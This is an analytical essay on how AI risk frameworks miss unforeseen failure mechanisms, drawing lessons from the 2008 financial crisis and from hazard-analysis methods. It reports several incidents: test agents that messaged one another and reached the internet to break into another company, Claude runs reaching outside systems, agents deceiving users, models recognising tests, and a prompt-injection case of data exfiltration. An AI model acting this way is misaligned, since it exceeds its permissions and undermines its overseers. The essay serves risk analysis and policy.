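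Commercial pressure ranks third. Anthropic's filing gives unusually exact figures for the pressure, but the evidence that money has changed safety decisions is thin and mixed. Slow accumulation ranks last because the case for it rests mainly on argument, and there is no agreed way to measure the most important quantity, people's ability to correct the process.

This order is a poor guide to how much harm each candidate could do. Slow accumulation might affect more people than any of the others, and the evidence for it would be weak at this stage even if Kulveit and colleagues were right. A company that worked only on the best-measured candidate would repeat the reasoning that keeps unmeasurable risks out of its framework.

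These mechanisms can also make one another worse. If a model looks safe partly because it recognises when it is being tested, a manager under financial pressure can justify releasing it. If thousands of firms then use that model, they all share any flaws the tests missed. A review that assessed each mechanism separately could find all of them tolerable and still underestimate the total risk.

All four candidates come from published work. Kulveit and Kasirzadeh are both among Hammond's co-authors, so the literature on interacting agents and the literature on slow accumulation are not fully independent. More importantly, the list cannot include a mechanism that nobody has imagined. In 1890, nobody reviewing Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age could have listed radioactivity, which physicists discovered in 1896.

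## How can a missing mechanism be found before it causes harm?

The channels that did the damage in 2008 and July 2026 combined things that people already understood, whereas radioactivity was still unknown in 1890. Analysts can find such combinations by following a procedure that makes them ask questions they would otherwise skip. Engineers have several of these procedures. However, *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) calls the search for hazards the weakest part of risk assessment and warns that standard methods don't guarantee a complete list. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method.

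### Mapping who controls what

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. This can happen even when every part works as designed. The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses that nobody will accept, and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses.
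2. Draw a map of every controller, which may be a person, a team or a program. Show what orders each one can give and what information comes back.
3. For each order, ask how it could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it too early or too late, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out what could cause each of these.

Asking how an order to stop a test could come too late raises useful questions, such as how soon an alert reaches a person, whether that person can stop the test alone, and what happens if a manager needs the results by Friday. An analyst who looked only for broken parts would have no reason to ask them.

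Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that does research inside a company and might leak the company's code. In one scenario, the safety team shuts the agent down too late because research managers resist and the team lacks the authority to insist. In another, the agent uses stored files to keep information through a memory reset. The paper appeared in June 2025, about a year before OpenAI's agents left one another messages on a server and staff let the test continue. But Mylius had limited the analysis to agents in everyday use, so a company that used the same scope would not have examined the kind of test that went wrong.

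Other studies had gaps in nearly the same place. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, wrote questions to help analysts find ways of losing control of an AI system, but left systems with several agents for future work. Carlucci and colleagues, in their analysis of coding agents, included the safety staff, the engineers and the agent as controllers. They found that an order to stop the agent could come too late because the decision was slow or the alert was delayed. But they assumed that the design of the company's systems limited communication between copies of the model. That assumption was false at OpenAI, and analysts who leave out a connection won't find the dangers that depend on it.

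Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method to examine how ordinary variations in people's work can combine. It drew their attention to model upgrades, which can change an agent's behaviour overnight while its monitors are still tuned to the previous model.

STPA depends heavily on judgement, and Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different maps. They did not rank the hazards they found, because they had no data on how often each occurs, so a company would still have to decide which to deal with first. The work need not take much staff time. Mylius describes a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found faults in the company's services. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though that estimate relies on hindsight and is probably too high.

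### Starting from the failure

In an ordinary stress test, an analyst chooses a bad scenario and calculates a bank's losses. In a reverse stress test, the analyst assumes the bank has failed and works back to what could have caused the failure. British regulators have required banks to do this since December 2010.

Suppose a bank has capital of 8 and bonds worth 80 that lose about 5 per cent of their value for each percentage point rise in interest rates. Each point costs the bank 4, so a rise of two points uses up its capital. An analyst then asks whether rates could rise by two points, and finds that they often have. Silicon Valley Bank had this kind of problem, which the Fed's severe scenarios would have missed.

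A reverse stress test doesn't require a probability, so nobody can dismiss a scenario as unlikely before working out what it would involve. IMF staff had dismissed Rajan's warning in that way.

The nearest equivalent proposed for AI is fishbone analysis. The analyst writes an event at the head of a fish-shaped diagram and adds possible causes as the bones. Ziosi and colleagues report that Koessler and Schuett recommended it in 2023 for very uncertain AI risks, but thought it unsuitable when causes interact in complicated ways, as they do when companies compete. Koessler and Schuett based their recommendation on a review of methods, not a trial on an AI system.

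OpenAI could have worked backward from the event "another company has been hacked, and our test agents did it". For this to happen, the agents must have a route to the internet, and monitoring must be missing or fail to stop them. Staff could have checked both conditions before the test.

The weakness of working back from an event is that somebody has to choose the right one. This is easier for banks because many different causes lead to the same event, in which the bank can't pay its lenders. AI developers have no single event that covers so much, so a team that works back only from a biological attack will miss the case of an agent that breaks into a company.

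### Bringing in other people

In open-ended red-teaming, testers choose their own ways to try to make a system fail. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields including cybersecurity, biological risk and international security, to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Some recent exercises have been much smaller. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, but they tested the companies' existing monitors, so they were less likely to reveal work that nobody was monitoring.

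Similar groups can find mostly different risks in the same system. For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues held two workshops on the same day about a London service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group spent two hours answering "what if" questions and found 61 risks. The other spent six hours examining how each step could fail and found 72. Fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other, and neither list overlapped much with the risks that staff had found earlier, partly by investigating incidents.

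Lists may agree better in a mature field. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, had equivalent expert teams study the same units of industrial plants, and their findings overlapped by 80 per cent. Each team missed 5 per cent of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The consultancy works in this field, so it has some interest in good results.

### Estimating what two lists missed

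An analyst can use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many hazards are on neither. Biologists count animals in a similar way. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. For hazards, the formula is:

estimated total = (hazards found by team A × hazards found by team B) ÷ hazards found by both

Suppose team A finds 30 hazards and team B finds 24, with 18 in common. Team A has found 18 of team B's 24, or three-quarters. If it has also found three-quarters of all the hazards, the total is 40. Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so about four are still missing.

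Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, tried this on a real project. Two contractors were competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle, and each kept a list of hazards. Independent safety auditors compared the lists halfway through the assessment and again at the end:

| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Found by contractor 1 | 46 | 40 |
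| Found by contractor 2 | 40 | 41 |
| Found by both | 22 | 35 |
| Found in total | 64 | 46 |
| Estimated total | about 84 | about 47 |

Halfway through, the estimate suggested that the contractors had missed about 20 hazards. Some of the entries concerned optional features that the ministry later dropped. Without those entries, the contractors had found 56 of an estimated 67 or 68 hazards. Differences between the two designs also explained some of the mismatch. Still, one contractor had missed excessive vibration and the other poor ventilation. The ministry told the winning contractor about some of its possible omissions.

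Each contractor spent about 350 hours on three tasks related to finding hazards, but comparing most of the entries took the auditors very little time. The main expense is a second team, which the ministry already had because of the competition.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 60 hazards. Half are obvious, and each team has a 90 per cent chance of finding any one of them. The other half are obscure, and the chance is 10 per cent. On average each team finds 30, and about 25 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 30 ÷ 25 = 36, and the teams have found 35, so it looks as if only one is missing, when 25 are, nearly all of them obscure.

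Teams with the same training tend to find the same dangers obvious, which makes the estimated total too low. This may have happened with Caseley and colleagues' final estimate of 47, because their contractors used the same safety standard and similar methods. The problem would be extreme for AI companies that borrow from one another's frameworks. If two companies list the same three dangers, the formula gives a total of three, even if both missed others.

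A large estimate is therefore more informative than a small one. If 30 risks appeared on both of Potts and colleagues' lists, which is about the most their result allows, the formula gives a total of about 146, of which the workshops had found 103. This figure is rough, because the groups used different methods and many risks matched only in part, but it suggests that the clinic should have kept looking for more risks.

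### Learning from incidents and near misses

When something goes wrong with an AI agent, an investigator can easily stop at the most immediate cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose looking for three kinds of cause. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors include its task, its tools and the information it receives. Cognitive errors are failures in how it observes, understands, decides or acts.

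Suppose an agent reads a web page that contains hidden instructions, follows them, and sends a user's private data to a stranger. This failure has three causes, and each suggests a different repair. The hidden text is a contextual factor, the agent's failure to distinguish it from the user's request is a cognitive error, and the software that failed to filter the page is a system factor.

To find out which of these mattered, investigators need the agent's activity logs, including its written reasoning, and details of how the system was built and which tools it used. Public incident databases rarely have this information because companies report to them voluntarily and leave out sensitive material. Ziosi and colleagues add that the databases favour events that attract attention, which may not be the most likely or the most harmful.

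METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a more detailed catalogue of 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, mostly Anthropic's reports on its models, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. In 25 cases the agent exceeded its task and deceived somebody, and in five its deception could have survived a closer look by the user. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch every case "if applied".

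That condition mattered, because OpenAI was still not monitoring its hacking tests two months after METR published the incidents in its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026. The finding about evidence is also of little use for judging agents that hide their actions well, because nobody would have caught them. METR acknowledges that much worse incidents may be missing.

Companies can also search their old records. Anthropic examined 141,006 runs of its hacking tests and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had reached other organisations' live systems. That is about one run in 23,500, so a reviewer who read a random sample of a thousand would probably have missed all six. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reported that Anthropic then asked METR to investigate independently.

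METR proposed a procedure for such investigations on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's announcement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would keep a log of incidents, and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the most serious ones. The researchers would establish what the agents did, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and judge whether the company's planned fix would remove it.

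For a full investigation, researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could also remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the Hugging Face incident was much less extensive. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a US federal body that could demand documents and testimony, because no existing agency has both the authority and the expertise.

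### The chance that the next incident is new

An incident list also gives a rough idea of how many types of incident it lacks. The method is called Good-Turing estimation, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked together as codebreakers in the Second World War. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) gives the formula in terms of animal species, and for incidents it becomes:

chance that the next incident is of a new type = types seen exactly once ÷ incidents recorded

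Suppose a company has recorded 200 incidents, and 14 of them are each the only one of their type. If an analyst removes one incident at random, there is a 14 in 200, or 7 per cent, chance that none of the remaining incidents is of the same type. The next incident should have about the same chance of being a new type.

Software engineers have used similar reasoning. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) cites Marcel Böhme's 2018 work, which treats software testing as a search for new species.

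The estimate assumes that future incidents will come from the same source as past ones. This is a poor assumption for AI, because a new model may have abilities and tools that earlier ones lacked. Suppose 50 of the 200 incidents involved more recent agents and the rest involved chatbots, and ten of the 14 unique incidents were among those 50. If most future incidents will involve agents, the better estimate is 10 ÷ 50, or 20 per cent. Even that figure may be too low once companies start running agents in large groups.

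The result also depends on how finely analysts divide incidents into types, and it doesn't show how harmful a new type would be. METR's catalogue can't support this kind of estimate, because METR chose the most interesting cases from its tests and found most of the catalogue's other cases in one company's reports.

### What could have caught the omission of 2008?

A reverse stress test had the best chance of finding the mechanism in time. A bank with leverage of 25 loses all its capital if its assets fall by 4 per cent, and it can fail sooner if its lenders withdraw their funding. An analyst could have calculated this without a theory of the housing market. The analyst could then have looked for assets that many banks owned and that could lose 4 per cent, and would have found mortgage securities among them.

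STPA could have shown that nobody was responsible for limiting borrowing across the whole financial system. According to Mylius, an investigator applied a related method for analyzing past accidents to the 2008 financial crisis, but only in 2012, when it was much easier to see which connections mattered. The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 was a near miss that the Fed could have studied more closely. Comparing lists from two teams of IMF macroeconomists would probably have been falsely reassuring, because both teams would have left out the same things.

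The false alarms would have been frequent but affordable. Chung and colleagues' figures imply that a country has a financial crisis in about one year in 20, so in the other 19 a bank that held more capital because of such a test would not have needed the extra capital. In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, estimated that each extra percentage point of capital would raise interest rates on bank loans by about 0.13 percentage points, which borrowers would pay even in years without a crisis.

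### What could have caught the omission of July 2026?

Near-miss analysis was the most promising method, because OpenAI staff had seen signs of the behaviour in May. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cites an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while". An investigator who asked why the agents tried to get internet access, as well as how they got it, would have had a reason to keep the tests paused.

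STPA could have worked even without those signs if the analyst had included tests and more than one agent in the analysis. Mapping the feedback each controller received would have shown that no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning and that the automatic scorer, as Platformer reported, did not check the transcripts. Estimates based on earlier incidents would have helped least, since few of those incidents involved hundreds of agents working together.

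False alarms are a bigger problem here. Carlucci and colleagues report that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderately serious alerts in five months, or nearly seven a day. Anthropic staff reviewed about 30 summaries of suspicious activity a week. Suppose a detector had caught all six of the runs that Anthropic later found, but had also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless runs. Reviewers would have had about 147 alerts to read, 141 of them false, which would take five weeks at 30 a week. A company that stopped all testing at every alert would complete very few tests.

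Most alarms don't require such an extensive response. Suppose OpenAI had received 50 warnings about its tests, only one of them right, and an engineer needed two days to check each. Checking them all would have taken 100 working days and found one real problem. Two days would have been enough to check a question such as whether supposedly separate agents could exchange files. By comparison, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the break-in.

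## How would AI risk frameworks be revised after another surprise?

After the 2008 financial crisis, economists and regulators worked out what had gone wrong, added banks to their models, collected new data, made specific bodies responsible for the whole financial system and ran regular stress tests. Within about ten years they had begun to loosen the rules. AI risk frameworks could be revised in the same stages, but the process may stall at the second, adding the missing mechanism, because many of the bodies that could respond to a new danger can only enforce an existing list of risks.

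### Who can add a new kind of risk?

| Route | Status in early December 2026 | Who could add a new kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | In use | The company's managers or board, at any time |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | Each company, or the European Commission for a particular model |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The state legislature |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The six companies that signed it, by agreement |
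| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Congress, under the July text |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The Commerce Department, through safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | A new regulator, if the law lets it refuse approval on new grounds |

Companies can revise their frameworks fastest. All twelve frameworks compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) included a procedure for updates. A board can order a change without anyone's permission, and OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can delay a release. But directors get most of their information from managers.

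The White House accord of September 2026 may help with that. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from the team and the auditor. The companies have agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December, a month before their minimum standards for the controls are due on 31 January 2027. According to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

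The auditors assess whether a company's controls work, which they can do well without asking which controls are missing. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could add a new risk at those meetings, but nobody can make them. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

The EU has the strongest existing power to deal with an unlisted risk. Under its code, companies should reassess their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss with their own model or a similar one suggests that the risks have changed. The company decides what to add, but an independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to a danger. After an evaluation, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk or withdraw the model. The AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, so the Commission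 can do this without a new law.

In California, companies must review their frameworks every year, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. But the statute itself defines catastrophic risk, so only the legislature can widen that definition. From 2027, a state department will recommend yearly updates to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers, but not to the kinds of harm it covers.

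### The three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in how easily that regulator could respond to something new.

The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, copies most of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk (U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). An official would review the rules for company frameworks every year and could demand better tests for the listed dangers. Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls this rule-making power "narrow". The official could also raise the amount of computing that brings a model under the law, set at 10^26 operations, but only Congress could lower it. If developers learned to train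 equally capable models with half as much computing each year, a model that now needs 10^26 operations would need 2.5 × 10^25 after two years and fall outside the law.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set safety standards and put its own evaluators inside companies. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability helps when a threat model leaves out a mechanism, because it can apply even if nobody listed the danger beforehand. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor, says the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed.

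The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator with that power can ask about a new danger before anyone is hurt, but it might never review a model that a company uses only internally.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then have to start again.

### A failure that spreads between companies

Suppose a factory recalls one brand of frozen meal. A wholesaler's AI agent misreads the notice as covering everything the factory makes, and warns its customers' agents. They order the food destroyed and pass the warning on. By evening, 600 firms have each lost $2 million of stock, or $1.2 billion in total. The agents run on models from three developers, and no agent escaped, hacked anything or disobeyed a user.

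Investigators would first have to find out what each agent told the others. Each firm has its own agents' logs, if it kept them. If three developers' models each run a third of the agents, and the agents exchange messages at random, two-thirds of the exchanges are between different developers' models. Any one developer has the reasoning on both sides of only one exchange in nine. Somebody would have to combine the records, and it is unclear which US agency could. Investigators would also need to know how many agents received the warning and ignored it, because the 600 losses alone don't show how easily such an error spreads.

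The American rules fit this case badly. The loss exceeds SB 53's $1 billion threshold if the 600 separate losses count as a single incident. But the law covers only harm caused by help with a weapon, a cyberattack, a serious crime or a model evading control, so it leaves out an honest mistake about frozen food. The July text of FRONTIER has the same gap. It also excludes harm that a model causes together with other software unless the model contributed materially, so each developer could blame the other two.

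The main state laws would impose no duties on the firms that let AI agents destroy stock without human approval. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to model developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. In Europe, serious harm to property counts as a serious incident whatever the mechanism, and the EU's code gives developers up to 15 days to report it. The first official account of the failure might therefore come from Brussels, even if most of the losses were in the United States.

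The earliest changes would probably be small and quick. Firms would require a person to approve destroying stock, and developers would train their models to check a recall with its source. Within months, the six companies in the accord might agree on a standard for messages between agents. Some would add a category to their frameworks for failures that spread between companies' agents, since none of the twelve frameworks that METR compared lists them.

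Getting new data and new authority would take longer. A sealed test of how errors spread would need all three developers' models, which no developer can arrange alone. The Commerce Department could run such a test if the developers volunteered, or require it if Congress had passed a law like SAFE. It could then repeat the test every year with new models and a different kind of error.

After two years without an incident, firms might ask to drop the human approvals. Their request would be reasonable, because approvals can slow the response to a genuine recall, and that delay can make people ill. The regulator would need to know whether better models or the approvals had prevented incidents.

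After all this, each developer might still assess only its own model, and the American definitions of catastrophic risk might stay the same. Central banks made a similar choice when they added banks to their models but kept the assumption that everyone understands how the economy works.

### What could block or distort a revision

People can learn from an incident only if the company discloses it. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and other organisations told Senate leaders that AI companies had not been "fully transparent" about cases in which they lost control of unreleased models. The letter gives no details, and its signatories were campaigning for stricter rules, but the laws do allow companies to leave some incidents unreported. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent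 danger to the public. It counts a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not have to be reported as a loss of control. The July FRONTIER text drops the requirement of death or injury.

Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed report can teach attackers how to repeat an incident. Companies can give the full report to a regulator and publish a shorter one. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976 from American pilots and others, who get some protection from penalties for unintentional mistakes. AI staff have no equivalent national system.

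Companies can also influence which risks the law lists. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only over an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The frozen-food failure would not be grounds for blocking a model, however large the loss. Hashim argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that passing such a bill could forestall stronger rules later. Anthropic said the draft reflected policies it had publicly supported since June.

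One good reason to keep the legal list of dangers short is that a government that can block a model for any reason might use that power against a company it dislikes. Another is that developers can't prepare for rules they don't know. A compromise would let the regulator demand information and tests for any plausible danger, but block a model only for a listed one.

Arguments about the cause could also delay a revision. In the example, the developers would blame the firms for giving agents too much power, and the firms would blame the models. Ziosi and colleagues find little stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of advanced AI, so experts might not settle the argument quickly. Economists still disagree about the causes of the 2008 financial crisis, but regulators raised bank capital requirements anyway, because a bank with more capital is safer under most of the explanations.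 Requiring a person to approve irreversible actions would also help whether the models or the firms were at fault.

A revision can also be too specific. After the summer's incidents, the accord included a promise that models would not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment language to FRONTIER, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. Both responses make sense because the same failure could easily happen again, but neither would help with agents that pass on a mistake while staying inside their permissions. A reviewer could look for related dangers by changing one feature of the last incident at a time. If the Hugging Face agents had belonged to several companies, or had shared a false belief instead of a way onto the internet, the result would have been closer to the frozen-food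 case.

### Deciding in advance what evidence forces a revision

People committed to a framework can explain away almost any single incident. One remedy is to agree beforehand on what evidence would be enough to revise it. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe any criteria that trigger an update to their frameworks, and the July FRONTIER text has a similar rule. But developers choose the criteria, so a company could promise to respond only to something very unlikely.

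A stronger rule might work like this. If companies report three incidents within a year that share a mechanism missing from their frameworks, each company has 60 days to add a test for it or publish its reasons for not doing so. If such incidents occur at random, with an average of m a year, then:

chance of at least three in a year = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

A serious problem that causes four incidents a year on average has a 76 per cent chance of triggering the rule, compared with 8 per cent for a harmless quirk that averages one. If the rule required only two incidents, those chances would rise to 91 and 26 per cent. Since triggering the rule leads only to a test or an explanation, the lower threshold may be worth the extra false alarms.

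Secrecy would weaken the rule. If companies report only half of their incidents, the serious problem produces two reports a year on average, and the chance of reaching three reports in a year falls from 76 to 32 per cent. Companies could also describe similar incidents in different terms so that no three seem to match, which is why an independent body would have to classify the incidents.

British monetary policy has had a rule of this kind since 1997. The governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister when inflation is more than one percentage point from its target. The governor wrote the first letter of the inflation surge in September 2021, but the Bank did not ask Bernanke to review its forecasting until 22 months later, in July 2023. An institution can therefore keep explaining its errors without changing its model. A rule for AI would probably need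 a second step, such as an outside review if the same mechanism appears again within a year.

Whoever writes a rule that a framework must be revised after, say, three incidents has to guess what the evidence will look like, and will tend to describe the last surprise. Managers may also treat the rule as permission to do nothing after two incidents. Waiting for several incidents is the wrong approach to a danger that could kill thousands of people the first time. For such dangers, a single near miss should be enough to require a revision, and the rule should let a board or regulator act before any incident.

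### How far does the comparison with economics hold?

Economists had one formal model to revise, whereas AI companies mostly have lists. When Gertler and Karadi added banks to a model, they could give the old and new versions the same shock and see how much worse the recession became. An AI company can quickly add an entry to a list, but it learns much less from doing so. The list has no equations connecting cyberattacks with commercial pressure, for example, so a new entry doesn't change the estimate for any other. The lesson about amplification still applies to AI, but developers would have to learn it from experiments with several systems at once.

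AI risk frameworks could also still share a blind spot. The twelve policies that METR compared don't all follow one standard model, but most concentrate on the same few threats.

AI systems also change much faster than banks. The European Central Bank took ten years to put banks into its main model, and the old model's data remained useful throughout. A test designed for one AI model may be out of date within months, and later models may recognise it as a test. Legislators can draft bills quickly. FRONTIER's sponsors revised an earlier proposal in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the July bill. But putting a law into effect takes longer, and several generations of models could appear during SAFE's 18-month wait.

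Regular tests are still worth having, but a fixed annual exercise like the Fed's early stress tests would not be enough. Testers would need to change the scenarios with each major model and keep some secret. Slowing AI development is another way to address the difference in speed. SAFE would let the Commerce Department limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues consider this its most important feature. Opponents can reply that a country that slows its own companies may fall behind its rivals, and that a regulator has no reliable way to measure growth in capabilities.

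Differences in who makes the rules weaken the comparison further. Public regulators set bank capital requirements, and most of the economists who built DSGE models earned nothing extra when those models omitted banks. An AI company writes its own framework and can lose money by adding a risk to it. It can also loosen its rules more easily. When the Fed wanted to relax its stress tests, it had to publish a proposal and invite comments, but a company can drop a category in a new version of its framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, so outsiders can criticise the reasoning but can't stop the change. The case for giving one public body responsibility for the whole system is therefore stronger in AI than it was in banking.

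The most serious difference is that an AI failure might leave no one able to make the revision. The 2008 financial crisis cost millions of people their jobs, but the institutions that had failed survived and could learn from it. An institution that revises its rules only after visible harm is relying on every first failure being survivable. Suppose ten unforeseen AI mechanisms each cause a serious failure over the coming decades, and each first failure has a 5 per cent chance of being impossible to recover from. The chance that at least one is unrecoverable is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. The ten mechanisms and the 5 per cent chance are invented figures, and smaller incidents may well give warning first, as agents did at OpenAI in May 2026.

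For failures of that size, the most useful lesson from banking is the value of capital, which protects a bank whatever causes the loss. The nearest equivalents in AI are isolation that doesn't depend on a model's good behaviour, human approval for irreversible actions, and a tested way to stop a system quickly. These are weaker than bank capital because a capable model might find a way around them, which a bad loan can't do. They also slow down harmless work every day, so a company has to accept the delays before it has an incident to justify them.
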